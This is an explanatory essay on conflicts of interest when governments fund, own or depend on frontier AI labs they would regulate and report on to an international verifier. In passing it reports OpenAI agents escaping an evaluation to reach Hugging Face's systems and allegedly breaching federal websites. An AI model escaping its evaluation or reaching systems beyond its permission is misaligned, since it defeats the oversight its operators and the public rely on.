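# Conflicts of interest when governments both regulate and sponsor frontier AI labs

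## What would a national AI authority do under an international agreement?

International agreements on dangerous technologies usually have two layers of supervision. A national office in each member state keeps track of the companies and sites the agreement covers, and an international organisation checks the office's reports. The treaties on nuclear material and chemical weapons both work this way, and an agreement on artificial intelligence probably would too. A national AI authority would collect information from the country's frontier AI labs (the companies and institutes that develop the most capable general AI models) and pass part of it to an international verifier, which would check whether states keep the agreement.

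As of late November 2026, no international AI agreement gives anyone the right to enter and inspect a lab or data centre on behalf of other states, and no country has a national AI authority of this kind. A few governments test models, including the United States through the Commerce Department's CAISSI and the United Kingdom through its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), but neither body answers to an international verifier.

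The two-layer arrangement creates a conflict of interest because the national authority works for a government that may also fund the labs, own part of them, buy their models for its armed forces or rely on them to stay ahead of a rival. An official who finds a violation then has to report something her government would rather keep from other countries.

### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites around the world, and since mid-2023 academics, companies and political leaders, the UN Secretary-General among them, have suggested an equivalent for AI. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described an organisation that would set safety standards, help states apply them and "possibly" monitor compliance. The "possibly" is deliberate, since they expected adequate monitoring across major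 geopolitical divides to be very hard. They also warned that the geopolitical gains from AI may leave states unwilling to regulate it properly. (Several of them worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which is worth knowing in a discussion of conflicts of interest.)

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, went into more detail, and much of it concerns domestic regulators. His scheme starts with what a company must tell its own government:

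- that it plans a frontier training run, the months-long computation that produces a new model;
- how it protects the computers and the finished model from theft and sabotage;
- which large data centres it operates, and which large computing jobs it hosts for foreign customers;
- how its models performed in safety tests.

The authority would start by collecting reports and end up issuing licences. Companies would at first only have to notify it of training runs, but later they would also have to submit risk assessments and perhaps ask for permission. Data-centre reports would lead to audits and inspections, and the authority could eventually refuse to let a company release a model that failed its tests.

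Belfield's International AI Agency would sit above these national regimes. It would write common standards, monitor compliance and spread access to the technology. Monitoring would begin with light checks that companies had published what they promised and that newly released models had gone through notification in their home countries. Remote cryptographic checks and visits to data centres would come later. For enforcement, Belfield proposes barring states from importing the most advanced AI chips unless the agency has certified their domestic regimes.

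Under the chip rule, a country's supply of chips depends on its certificate, so a regulator that reports a serious violation puts the whole national industry at risk, and its government will know it. Belfield gives the international agency a mandate to promote AI as well as police it, as the IAEA has for nuclear energy. He also proposes a US-led partnership of governments and companies to carry out frontier training runs, which would leave the American regulator overseeing its own government's project.

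How much this matters depends on what the verifier examines. Belfield contrasts his agency with the International AI Organisation that Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, modelled on the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering. Trager's organisation would certify jurisdictions by judging whether a country's rules and regulator are good enough, then leave the labs to the regulator. Belfield's agency would monitor projects, meaning particular firms and data centres, and might inspect them itself. He reasonably calls this a spectrum, but a verifier at the jurisdiction end would have little to rely on between reviews except what the national authority tells it.

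Critics of the IAEA comparison argue that states disagree about how dangerous AI is, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield's strongest answer is on intangibility. A finished model may be a file, but producing one takes buildings, electricity and scarce chips, and he projected that a frontier training run could draw five gigawatts by 2030. This argument holds only while progress keeps coming from ever larger computations, and Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken it. He hoped that government testing would produce evidence of the danger. Some emerged unintentionally in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the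 UN's scientific panel on AI called the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of a path to losing control.

### How far governments have got

Most frontier AI labs are American or Chinese, so the talks between those two governments matter most, but progress has been slow. In 2024 an American delegation went to Switzerland to discuss runaway AI and found its Chinese counterparts more interested in US export controls, four participants told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). That November the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue. In September they announced a channel for warning each other of AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet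 by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, as VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU could find no content or date for them (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Neither AsiaOne nor WGCU mentions a separate session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami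 in mid-December.

Even the modest incident channel depends on domestic reporting rules that are only partly in place. Paul Triolo, a China and technology consultant, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make major AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. When Belfield wrote in 2024, a US executive order imposed reporting duties for large training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Biometric Update reports that the federal process that has since emerged is voluntary, while California and the European Union impose binding duties.

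In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The UN General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on AI for 15 December. But Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and an agreement without the United States would leave out many of the labs it was meant to cover. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis.

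### From the lab to the verifier

Suppose such an agreement existed and required states to declare every training run above 10^26 floating-point operations, or individual steps of arithmetic. Belfield described this figure in 2024 as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. If a lab planned such a run for 1 September, information about it would have to pass through several parties.

The lab reports first, and it knows more about the training run than anyone who handles the report later. It has to estimate the size of the run in advance, and when the run is close to the threshold, the estimate can easily come out below it. The lab can also decide what counts as one run. A base model trained with 0.8 × 10^26 operations and a second stage of training with 0.7 × 10^26 add up to 1.5 × 10^26, well over the threshold, but a lab that treats them as two projects has nothing to declare. A lab can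 also file late or not report at all.

The authority can check a lab's account of a training run against evidence from the data centre. Belfield cites a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the test reveals nothing to the auditor about the content of the computation. This works as a cross-check on the lab only if the auditor controls the test. If the lab owns the data centre and only submits usage reports, both the account and the evidence come from the same company.

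The declaration then goes to the national AI authority, which can distort it in ways that hardly look dishonest. The authority can accept the lab's method of counting, ask for more details and hold the file until they arrive, or schedule the audit for a month after the run has ended. It can also avoid looking very hard, since it only has to report what it finds.

Other parts of the government would then review the declaration, since an authority would seldom write to a foreign body without clearance. A foreign ministry could delay the declaration until after a summit. A security agency could remove the run's location or have the run reported only as part of a quarterly total. If the defence ministry is the customer, its lawyers may argue that the agreement does not cover the run.

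The verifier receives either a declaration or a clean report, which is the authority's statement that it found no violation. It can compare this with what labs publish and what other states tell it. The verifier could still fail to pass on what it learns, because member states would probably govern it, as they govern the IAEA, and some of them may not want a quarrel with a powerful government.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the lab, the authority and the ministry each pass on an unwelcome fact 90% of the time. The verifier then hears of it 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the authority and the ministry both have a reason to protect the lab, and each passes the fact on only half the time, the verifier hears of it about 23% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5). A government's stake in a lab can do this much damage because it affects both the authority and the ministry.

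### Why a verifier would want an intermediary

Given all that, why not send inspectors straight to the labs?

An international agreement would need national authorities mainly for legal reasons. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) points to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has 193 member states and a verification system backed by international law. It still cannot make a private company in San Francisco hand over its model evaluations. Treaties bind states, which can then bind their companies using search powers, fines and courts that an international organisation lacks. Even an international verifier's own inspections would therefore need domestic law to give inspectors access to company premises.

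A national authority's staff also speak the local language, deal with the same engineers every month and can tell an odd declaration from an ordinary one. The arrangement helps the labs too, as Belfield expects them to dislike supplying the same information to a dozen governments in a dozen formats.

Labs also have secrets to protect. Their training methods, security arrangements and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are very valuable to competitors and spies. A lab will share them more readily with an office that answers to the courts of the lab's own country than with an organisation that has staff from rival states. Governments have the same preference. Triolo told VOA that the durability of the US–China incident channel would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

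The drawback is that the verifier relies on the national authority for information about the labs. When an authority reports no violations, the verifier cannot easily tell whether the labs complied or the inspection was lax. Relying on the authority also delays the verifier, which matters when a training run lasts only months. Belfield thought that international governance could focus on five to ten companies. If several of those are based in one country, a single compromised authority could hide a large share of the world's frontier development.

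### Sponsor, regulator and reporter

Several terms for what can go wrong here sound alike and mean different things.

A **conflict of interest** exists when someone who owes others an honest judgment also has an interest that could sway it. A judge who owns shares in the company on trial has one even if she rules fairly, because the conflict comes from her position.

A government, ministry or agency has a **dual role** when it both promotes an industry and regulates it. For example, until 2012 Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, was part of METI, the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

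**Regulatory capture** is the outcome in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Critics' standard example is the US Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to restrain the railways but later helped shield them from competition by lorries. A dual role makes capture easier, but an agency with no promotional duties can also be captured if its inspectors all hope for jobs in the industry.

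**Formal independence** is the legal protection a regulator has from outside pressure, such as a fixed term during which no minister can dismiss its head. **Independence in practice** is how far the regulator makes decisions without direction from government or industry. A regulator whose head has a fixed term but seeks the minister's direction before every decision is independent only formally. An office inside a ministry, by contrast, may decide freely for years because successive ministers leave it alone, but it can lose that freedom when the next minister is appointed.

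Under an AI agreement, a government could have three roles at once. As a sponsor, it funds a lab, owns part of it, buys from it or strategically depends on it, and wants it to succeed. As a regulator, it makes the lab follow the rules. As a reporter, it tells the verifier when the lab, or the government itself, has broken them.

Reporting to an international verifier creates a conflict of interest separate from the one between sponsoring and regulating labs, because disclosing a violation could embarrass the authority's country in front of a rival. Even an authority that regulates well could discover an undeclared training run, stop it and fine the lab, then falsely tell the verifier that it found no violations. An authority could also report faithfully but regulate poorly, by forwarding every document it receives while asking the labs for almost nothing. A law that moved the regulator out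 of the sponsoring ministry might reduce the conflict between sponsoring and regulating, but it would not by itself give the authority a reason to disclose embarrassing violations.

The US–China talks already show one official both arranging safety cooperation and backing domestic labs. In November, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent described a channel for the two sides to warn each other promptly about serious AI incidents. Ten days later, AsiaOne reports, he said that American labs had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

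## How are governments tied to the labs they would report on?

Each way of sponsoring a lab gives a government something different to lose if its national AI authority reports a violation. The officials in charge can also have their own money or jobs at stake.

Ownership attracted the most attention in 2026 because the US government spent much of the year discussing whether to take shares in OpenAI and its competitors. By early December it had taken none. But France, China and Abu Dhabi already had public money in AI labs, and the US government had several less obvious ties to American labs.

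### The American talks about owning labs

The idea of a public shareholding came partly from the industry. Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary report in *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies*, citing an unnamed source, that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea with the Trump administration in early 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI publicly called for a national wealth fund that would give citizens a share of the gains from AI.

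Senator Bernie Sanders went much further on 2 June, with a bill that would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock. They would pay in shares, and the public fund holding those shares would get votes and board seats (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Three days later, Trump told reporters that the public could become partners in the AI companies. Senior officials had already held preliminary talks with AI companies about buying shares, according to a NOTUS report cited in The Straits Times' *Trump says his team will ‘look into’ US taking stake*.

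In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5% of the company. That stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, according to Financial Express' *Trump asked Intel for 10% of the company*. OpenAI wanted the other leading labs to give similar stakes. The talks were very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

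Anthropic apparently took no part. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) notes that both the company and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. The company does favour spreading the gains in some form. Axios cites a paper in which Anthropic argued for investment accounts for the public, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI.

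Trump returned to the subject in an interview with TIME on 28 September. He ruled out nationalising the labs, but when the interviewers asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in Intel, he said "I might. Maybe I could do that." In the transcript (TIME, 2026), he also warned that regulation could put companies out of business, and said of the AI race that "we're winning against the world by a lot, and I want to keep winning". An authority working for him could easily guess which findings he would not welcome.

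As of early December, nobody had explained how the government would acquire the shares, and both the 5% stake and the Sanders bill remained proposals.

### What a shareholder would lose

Suppose the government owned 5% of OpenAI at the March valuation, and its authority discovered that the lab had hidden a training run from the verifier. If the news cut the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose about $4.3 billion. Under the Sanders bill, it would own half the shares and lose $42.6 billion, as much as the whole 5% stake is worth.

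A government that owned shares in a lab would also profit from regulating it leniently. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* notes that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which gives the government a financial incentive to help the company grow. When OpenAI's offer became public, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win the administration's favour.

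Owning 5% of a lab's shares would give the US federal government a financial interest in the lab even when its 21% tax on corporate profits does not, because a lab with no profits pays no profit tax. This is part of why a small shareholding matters. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to Lichtenberg, but its shares were worth hundreds of billions. The value of those shares depends on what investors expect, and it can fall the day after a bad report. A company that loses money also has to keep raising money, so a government that owned part of OpenAI would have an interest in keeping other investors calm.

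Owning shares in a lab would give a government a reason to make the lab safer, but also a reason to keep violations quiet. An accident at OpenAI could wipe out the government's investment whether or not anyone reported the accident to a verifier, so a government with shares might want a regulator that catches problems early. A lab that hides a training run, however, may lose nothing unless the authority reports it.

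OpenAI's plan for every leading lab to contribute a similar stake would address the risk that a government with shares in only one lab would favour it over its competitors. But equal stakes could be worse for an international verifier. If the US government owned part of OpenAI alone, the verifier could still partly trust the US government's reports on Anthropic and Google. If it owned part of every leading lab, it would have a reason to protect the whole industry.

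### The Intel precedent

Trump's model for this is Intel, the American chipmaker. In August 2025 the government bought 433.3 million new Intel shares at $20.47 each, about 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion. Very little of this was new money. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) traces $5.7 billion to grants that Intel had won but not yet received under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law subsidising American chip factories. The remaining $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme for making chips for the military. In effect, the government turned a subsidy into a shareholding, which would be harder with a company to which it has promised no such grants. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* raises this difficulty about a possible deal with Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips.

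The government has made a large paper gain on its Intel stake. According to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, the stake was worth as much as $61 billion at its peak, then fell to roughly $41 billion by late October. That $20 billion paper loss came within weeks, in an ordinary sell-off, and was more than twice what the government had paid for the shares.

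Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* recounts that Intel described the government's holding as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. A similar stake in a lab would keep officials from running the company as shareholders, but the government would still have a financial interest in it. For a verifier, a passive stake may even be the worst kind, because it gives the government a reason to hide violations without giving it any new way to learn of them. The board seats in the Sanders bill would let the public's representatives see much more of what a lab was doing, but if the board had approved an illegal training run, the government would be reporting on itself.

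A president can also pressure a company without having any shareholder rights. Days before the Intel deal, Trump called for the company's chief executive to resign over past ties to China, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Trump then suggested to the chief executive that Intel give the government a 10% stake, and he agreed.

The US government now has share deals with many companies besides Intel. CBS News puts the number of companies at 41, citing the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, while Mint counted 43 deals in late October, worth around $30 billion in total. Some of those deals give the government only the right to buy shares later, and most of the quantum computing deals had yet to close. Tad DeHaven of Cato told CBS News that the government should act as a neutral referee, and that trouble starts when "the referee now has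 a personal stake in the teams".

In the United States, the Commerce Department both invests in technology companies and regulates them. It made the Intel investment, and in October it announced four more deals in chips and energy. It also licenses exports of AI chips and houses CAISSI. Under a January 2026 rule, companies that sell certain AI chips to China must give the US government a share of the proceeds, which Mint's *Maybe I should do it* estimates at 15–20%. If the government bought a stake in OpenAI as it did in Intel, Commerce could both hold the shares and be responsible for reporting OpenAI's violations to the verifier.

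### State shareholders in France, China and Abu Dhabi

France already has public money in Mistral, the closest thing it has to a frontier AI lab. When Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, the investors included Bpifrance, a public investment bank owned jointly by the French state and the state-owned Caisse des Dépôts. Mistral did not say how much Bpifrance contributed.

France could probably bear the financial loss from reporting a violation by Mistral, but the political loss would be larger. President Macron has urged people on television to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT, and France has no comparable lab. The part of government that promotes business would also be close to any reporting. France set up an AI evaluation institute, INESIA, in January 2025. The economics ministry's enterprise directorate, whose job is to help French businesses grow, steers it jointly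 with the prime minister's defence and security secretariat.

In China, some of the public money comes from cities. Zhipu, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, raised more than 1 billion yuan (about $137 million) in March 2025 from investors that included state funds in Hangzhou. The same month, it received another 500 million yuan from Huafa, a conglomerate owned by the city of Zhuhai. The Cyberspace Administration of China registers chatbots before companies offer them to the public. If it found a violation at Zhipu, those cities would bear part of the financial loss.

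The central government would worry instead about US export restrictions. The United States put Zhipu on its export blacklist in January 2025, alleging that the company helped modernise China's military, which Zhipu disputed. A confirmed violation would give the United States a reason to tighten the restrictions, so the central government could have more to lose from an honest report than any of Zhipu's shareholders.

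Abu Dhabi, one of the United Arab Emirates, owns shares in other countries' labs. Its investment company MGX, which the state fund Mubadala and the Emirati AI company G42 founded in 2024, invested in OpenAI that October. In January 2025, MGX joined OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle as one of the first funders of Stargate, a project to build data centres in the United States. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser and chairs the council responsible for Abu Dhabi's AI policy.

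The American authority would report on OpenAI's work in the United States, so Abu Dhabi's shares would not directly affect the report. But they could affect the response to it. If the UAE had a seat on the verifier's governing board, its representative would vote on how to treat a company that the representative's government partly owns.

### Subsidies and contracts

Governments also help labs with land, electricity and computing power. In July 2025 the US Energy Department chose four federal sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where private companies could build AI data centres and the power plants to run them. In Abu Dhabi, G42 is building a large data-centre complex for OpenAI and other customers.

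A subsidy of this kind makes a government dependent on the lab it helps, because the government recovers what it spent on land and power lines only if the lab stays and grows. A lab facing a damaging report can threaten to build its next data centre somewhere else. Local politicians will feel the threat first. Trump, defending data centres to TIME, pointed to Loudoun County in Virginia, which he said made $1.5 billion from them. Although a county would not itself report to an international verifier, one that relies on this income would call its members of Congress.

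The problem is more serious at the Emirati complex. If a UAE authority reported an undeclared training run there, it would be reporting on a site built by a company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is the country's national security adviser.

Contracts matter more for how the government uses the product than for the money. In June 2025 the US Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for national security. That is less than half a percent of the value of the proposed 5% stake. France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement in January 2026 that gives the services access to Mistral's models, but it did not disclose the agreement's value.

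A defence ministry could lose the use of the model if a report led to a suspension, and staff who had built it into their daily work would have to find a replacement. An investigation might also show foreign inspectors what the armed forces use the model for. The ministry could therefore press for silence on grounds of secrecy alone, even if it had no wish to protect the company. The authority would find this hard to refuse because the need for secrecy may well be real.

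### Strategic dependence

Even a government with no shares or contracts may believe that its security or prosperity depends on a lab. Trump said on 60 Minutes in November that he was open to safety guardrails, but warned that the United States would face an "unbelievable disadvantage" against China without continued development, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Recounts Asking an AI Executive if He Liked Orange*. A government that thinks this way would expect to lose three months of its lead if a violation halted a lab's training for three months.

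This tie is harder to deal with than the others because a government can sell its shares or let a contract expire, but it cannot stop caring whether its rival gets ahead. No one can measure the loss from falling behind, so officials can always argue that it outweighs the benefit of an honest report.

A government may go as far as intervening in who runs a company it considers essential, as happened at Nvidia in November. The board removed Jensen Huang as chief executive and reinstated him less than two weeks later, after Trump intervened. According to Mint, Trump told CNBC that keeping Huang was imperative for the United States to maintain its lead over China. At the time, lawmakers were examining whether Nvidia's chips had reached China through Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in breach of American export controls. Huang has said that, to his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert any chips.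 Any official looking into the same question would have known that the president wanted Huang in his job.

A government that depends on a lab can still be tough on it. When TIME asked about reports that OpenAI's agents had breached federal websites, Trump threatened companies with penalties "that are not going to be acceptable to them", although he added that he did not have to destroy the industry. He also said on 60 Minutes that his officials had warned an executive at one of the big AI companies to get ready for jail, and that the executive then "totally changed everything". Trump did not name the executive, give a date or say what the alleged wrongdoing was, and nobody has corroborated the account.

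If it did happen, it would set a worrying precedent for a verifier. The government would have found serious misconduct at a major lab and stopped it with a phone call. Without a formal finding, the authority would have nothing in its files to pass on.

Britain depends on labs partly because it wants their investment. In July 2025 its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The company would explore investing in British data centres, and the two sides would look for uses of its models in public services. The memorandum is not legally binding and involves no payment. But the same department runs UK AISI, and the memorandum provides for OpenAI to share technical information with the institute. If UK AISI embarrassed OpenAI, the department could lose investment, and the institute could lose information that OpenAI shares voluntarily.

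### Officials' own money and careers

The last kind of tie is personal. Trump holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, according to financial disclosures cited by CBS News. The latest filing, released on 19 November, shows purchases of up to $265,000 in September and sales of up to $15,000. The White House says that independent institutions manage his investments and that neither he nor his family directs them. IBTimes UK notes that the filing does not show that he chose the trades or used government information.

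Outside management makes it less likely that the president trades on what he knows from his office, but he can still find out what he owns because the filings are public. Nvidia sells the chips that frontier training runs require, so its sales could fall if a violation led governments to restrict those runs. Lower sales would hurt the president's own savings, and the authority's chief would work for him.

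Trump has also considered having the government buy Nvidia shares. "I would have loved it, but I don't want to get sued," he told CNBC on 23 November, and a day later he told the New York Post that it was probably not too late. If the government did buy them, it and the president would both own shares in a company whose foreign sales the government controls.

Officials' future jobs are harder to trace than their shares. Axios reported in June that Sriram Krishnan, the deputy to the White House's AI chief, was about to leave and planned to start a large AI consulting group. Nothing suggests that the plan influenced his work in government. Still, any official who hopes to advise AI companies later has a reason to stay on good terms with them while in office. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, later became a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral, and in 2023 he argued publicly against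 strict rules for models like Mistral's in the EU's AI Act.

In these cases an honest report would hurt the official but might not hurt the government itself, so selling the state's shares would not remove the conflict. This conflict is also easier for a verifier to see in some countries than in others. American law requires the president to disclose his investments, whereas China does not publish its officials' assets at all. A verifier that judged governments by their known conflicts would therefore be hardest on the countries that disclose the most.

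### Which body would have to report

The last column of the table names the existing body that comes closest to a national AI authority.

| Country | Tie | Amount | Status in early December 2026 | Body that would have to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5% stake in OpenAI | About $42.6 billion at the March valuation | Proposal, in very preliminary talks when reported in July | CAISSI, in the Commerce Department |
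| United States | 50% stock tax on the largest AI companies | About $426 billion for OpenAI alone | Bill in Congress | CAISSI |
| United States | 9.9% of Intel | $8.9 billion paid; worth about $41 billion in late October | Signed August 2025 | The Commerce Department, which made the investment |
| United States | Defense Department contract with OpenAI | Up to $200 million | Signed June 2025 | CAISSI |
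| United Kingdom | Memorandum with OpenAI on investment and public services | None | Signed July 2025, not binding | UK AISI, in the department that signed |
| France | Bpifrance's investment in Mistral | Not published; part of a €1.7 billion round | Completed September 2025 | INESIA |
| France | Armed forces' agreement with Mistral | Not published | Announced January 2026 | INESIA |
| China | City-backed investments in Zhipu | Part of a round of over 1 billion yuan, plus 500 million yuan | Completed March 2025 | Cyberspace Administration of China |
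| United Arab Emirates | MGX's investment in OpenAI | Not published | Completed October 2024 | CAISSI for OpenAI's American work; no obvious body for data centres in the UAE |

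## How does a sponsor's interest distort what a regulator reports?

Most theories in economics and political science about why regulators go easy on the industries they oversee involve companies lobbying the state. A government with a stake in a lab can pressure its own AI authority directly, because it appoints the authority's head, sets its budget and decides what it may tell other countries. Either kind of pressure can lead a regulator to issue a misleading report that finds no problems, but measures against lobbying do little about pressure from the government.

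### How an industry captures its regulator

In 1971 the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, attacked the belief that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. As a rule, he argued, an industry acquires its regulation and gets most of the benefit. The state can tax, forbid and compel, and companies can use those powers to win subsidies, keep out competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Politicians go along because they need votes and money. The companies that gain will fight for the policy, while each member of the public loses too little to bother finding out about it. (Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.)

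One of Stigler's examples is the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when lorries were starting to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, Stigler found looser limits where farms had many lorries, where rail journeys were long enough that lorries posed little threat to the railways, and where the roads were good. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states for four-wheeled lorries, but only a quarter for six-wheeled ones. A state that cared only about protecting its roads would also have allowed heavier lorries on better ones.

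Stigler thought it pointless to preach to regulators. He wrote that reformers could get a different commission only by changing its political support and no longer rewarding commissioners for serving the industry. By the same logic, an ethics code would do little to change an AI authority whose head depends for her next job on the minister who holds the lab's shares.

Later work focused on information. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, modelled regulation with Congress at the top, an industry at the bottom and an agency in between. They found that an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, which they measured by how much less Congress knows than the industry. Interest groups have good reason to lobby for silence, because an agency can hide a finding by claiming that it found nothing, and its superiors will struggle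 to prove otherwise. The remedy in the model is to reduce interest groups' stake in regulation, so that silence is worth less to them.

*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews this three-level approach alongside models of other ways to influence an agency, including jobs for former officials, selective information and threats.

An AI agreement would add a verifier above the government. Models of regulatory capture usually assume that whoever the regulator answers to wants the truth, but a government might want the truth for itself and prefer that the verifier not learn it. The verifier would want the truth too, but it could not promote or dismiss the regulator's staff.

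### How common is capture?

People allege regulatory capture far more often than they prove it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) discusses an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advising a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision of the railroads, that this supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would side with the railroads more as it aged. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter, which scholars have quoted ever since as evidence of capture, shows only what one man with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

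Some well-known examples of capture are poorly supported. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more spectrum to broadcasting, supposedly to protect existing stations from competition. Moss and Carpenter, in the same book's *Conclusion*, report that there is essentially no evidence for that motive, and that listeners and manufacturers also supported the decision. They distinguish weak capture, which makes a regulation less useful than it could be, from strong capture, which makes it do more harm than good, and they suspect that strong capture is rare.

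The most detailed study of industry influence in AI is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions that January and February. Interviewees brought up agenda-setting in 15 sessions, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. Most worried that companies would get weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that shut out competitors, but most did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The sample was small and included nobody then working for a company that develops such models, so the study is better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of how often they succeed.

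Newer work has the same limit. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in news coverage of major AI events, but these are better evidence of companies' tactics than of whether the tactics work. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information related to AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters for the same length of text, which is evidence against the idea that they overwhelm regulators with technical material. Any influence they have over the facts regulators rely on probably comes through private meetings and what they choose to withhold.

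Wei and colleagues count a case as capture only if industry influence caused an outcome that harms the public interest. By that definition, a ministry that buries a finding to protect its own shares has not been captured if the lab never asked for help, but it still misleads the verifier. Wei and colleagues recommend stricter ethics rules and more transparency about industry contacts, but these would not stop the ministry, because there may be no contact to disclose.

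The two kinds of pressure can also combine. Several of Wei's interviewees described companies arguing against regulation on grounds of national security or competitiveness, including that it would lose the United States an "AI arms race" with China. James Kwak, a legal scholar who contributed to Carpenter and Moss's book, uses the term "cultural capture" for cases where regulators adopt an industry's view of the world and sincerely believe that helping the industry serves the public. Companies don't need to persuade a government of this if it already thinks its security depends on its labs.

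### Pressure from above

Research on American mines offers some evidence that politicians can influence a regulator independently of industry. According to Moss and Carpenter, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer studied how the Mine Safety and Health Administration responded to accidents and found that political appointees measurably affected enforcement, beyond the industry's influence. Christopher Carrigan reached a related conclusion about the Minerals Management Service, the offshore drilling regulator that many people considered captured after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Companies pressured it, but voters and legislators also pushed it to favor the industry, and legislators had given it potentially incompatible aims. Neither agency had to report to a foreign body, a duty that would give politicians a further reason to interfere.

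Suppose an AI authority suspects that a lab has carried out an undeclared training run, and the government owns part of the lab.

The minister might have prevented the problem by appointing someone to run the authority who considers the agreement a nuisance, even if that person isn't corrupt. The minister could also leave the job to an acting head who hopes to be made permanent. Dismissing the head also works. Staff at the US Commerce Department's AI testing body have already seen from the removal of directors how insecure the top job can be. A deputy who has watched her boss leave after an awkward finding knows without being told that another could put her own job at risk.

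Budget cuts are a less conspicuous way to distort what a regulator reports. An authority with enough engineers to visit every large data centre once a quarter has a fair chance of noticing a three-month training run. If a cut reduces that to one visit a year, the whole run can take place between visits. The minister can describe the cut as an efficiency saving, perhaps sincerely.

A government can also change what the authority is allowed to examine. It might exempt military work and then classify a suspicious training run as military. The authority would then truthfully report no violations within its remit. A government may need only to issue an order to make such a change, whereas companies have to lobby for it. Wei's interviewees described attempts to widen the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act and to raise the computing threshold above which stricter rules apply.

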